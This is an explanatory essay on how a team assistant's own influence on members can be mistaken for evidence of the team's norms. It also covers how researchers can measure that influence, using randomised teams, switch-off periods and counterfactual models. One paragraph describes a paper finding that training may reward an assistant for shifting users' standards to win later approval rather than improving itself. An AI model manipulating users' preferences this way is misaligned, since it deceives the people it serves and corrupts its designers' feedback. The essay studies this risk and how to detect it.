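### Why agreement isn't independent evidence

In the ultimatum game, the agent's own offers cancelled out of Bayes' rule. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) states the general principle that an agent should treat its actions as interventions and learn only from their effects. An assistant that counted its own messages as evidence of the team's norms would be reinforcing its own beliefs. Excluding those messages avoids this, but the assistant also influences what everyone else writes, and that influence is harder to remove.

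Suppose, using invented figures, that members post summaries in threads 90% of the time if the team has a norm of doing so, and 50% of the time if it doesn't. Each summary a member posts in a thread multiplies the odds in favour of the norm by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and ten in a row multiply them by about 357. But suppose the assistant has been posting its own summaries in threads for months. Members of a team without the norm may have copied it and now also use threads 90% of the time. In that case, each summary multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the ten summaries are no evidence for the norm. An assistant that ignored its own influence would still multiply the odds by about 357.

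Even if the copied habit has since become a norm that members enforce, their agreement doesn't confirm that the assistant's original guess was right.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) replaces the fixed reward function of the standard decision process with one that can change and that the AI system can influence. An action can then be good by the members' later standards but bad by their earlier ones, so the designers have to decide which standards count. The paper shows that existing training methods may reward questionable influence. For example, an assistant scored on the members' approval six months later can raise its score by changing their standards instead of improving its own behavior.

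People can make the same mistake as the assistant. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model a group of users who tell an AI system what they believe and hear back a summary of everyone's beliefs. Each user treats the summary as independent evidence, although it contains that user's own earlier opinion. The AI system then learns from the users' increased confidence and passes it on again. The group becomes certain of something false if:

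number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

A trust of 1 means giving someone else's belief as much weight as one's own. With 20 users and a trust of 0.2 in both directions, the product of these three numbers is 0.8 (20 × 0.2 × 0.2), and the group finds the truth. With a trust of 0.25 in both directions, the product is 1.25, and the group settles on a false belief. The model assumes that a fixed truth exists, which is less clear for a norm than for a fact.

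An assistant can also distort what members learn about one another. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models networks in which people see each other's opinions only after an AI system has altered them. If an assistant polishes everyone's messages, for instance, members may conclude that their colleagues expect more politeness than they actually do.

### Separating the assistant's influence from the group's norm

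The most direct way to measure the assistant's effect is to compare teams that have it with teams that don't. Suppose half of all summaries are in threads at first. A year later, the share is 80% in teams with the assistant and 60% in the others. The ten-point rise in the other teams presumably has other causes, which leaves 20 points for the assistant. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, such a comparison would distinguish a lag of 0.1 from one of 0.3, a difference that doesn't show in the assistant's accuracy.

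To measure how much an assistant changes teams' norms, a company would have to choose whole teams at random to receive it and compare them with the rest. If it gave the assistant to only half the members of each team, the others would still read their colleagues' messages and pick up the same habits. Comparing whole teams gives an average over many teams, so it can't show which of one team's norms came from the assistant.

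The assistant could test whether it is changing the group's norms by posting summaries in threads in some months and in the channel in others, then checking whether members follow. It would need to leave enough time between the two conditions for the influence of the first to fade, because Lyu and colleagues' participants still showed the chatbot's influence after two weeks.

The team could also switch the assistant off for a while. A practice that then stops was probably never a norm of the team, but one that continues could have come from either the team or the assistant. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) uses a similar design to study cooperation. People first play in groups that include bots, labelled as human or AI, and then make one-to-one decisions, which show whether the group's norm persists outside the group.

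Without a comparison group, researchers can try to estimate what would have happened. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) trains a model to predict how users' preferences would have developed under a different recommender system. The accuracy of these predictions depends on the model, and outside a simulation researchers can't check them directly because they can't observe how the same users' preferences would have developed under the other system.

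Qiu and colleagues looked instead for sudden changes in WildChat conversations around three dates when a new version of GPT replaced an old one. On their main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages began to decline faster after each date. When they followed individual heavy users, the effect was in the same direction on all six of their measures but statistically significant on only two. They call the evidence preliminary and recommend randomised trials, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for only some users.

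A simpler option for a team about to add an assistant is to keep a record of how members behaved before it arrived. The assistant can't have influenced that behavior, although the record becomes less useful as the team changes for other reasons.
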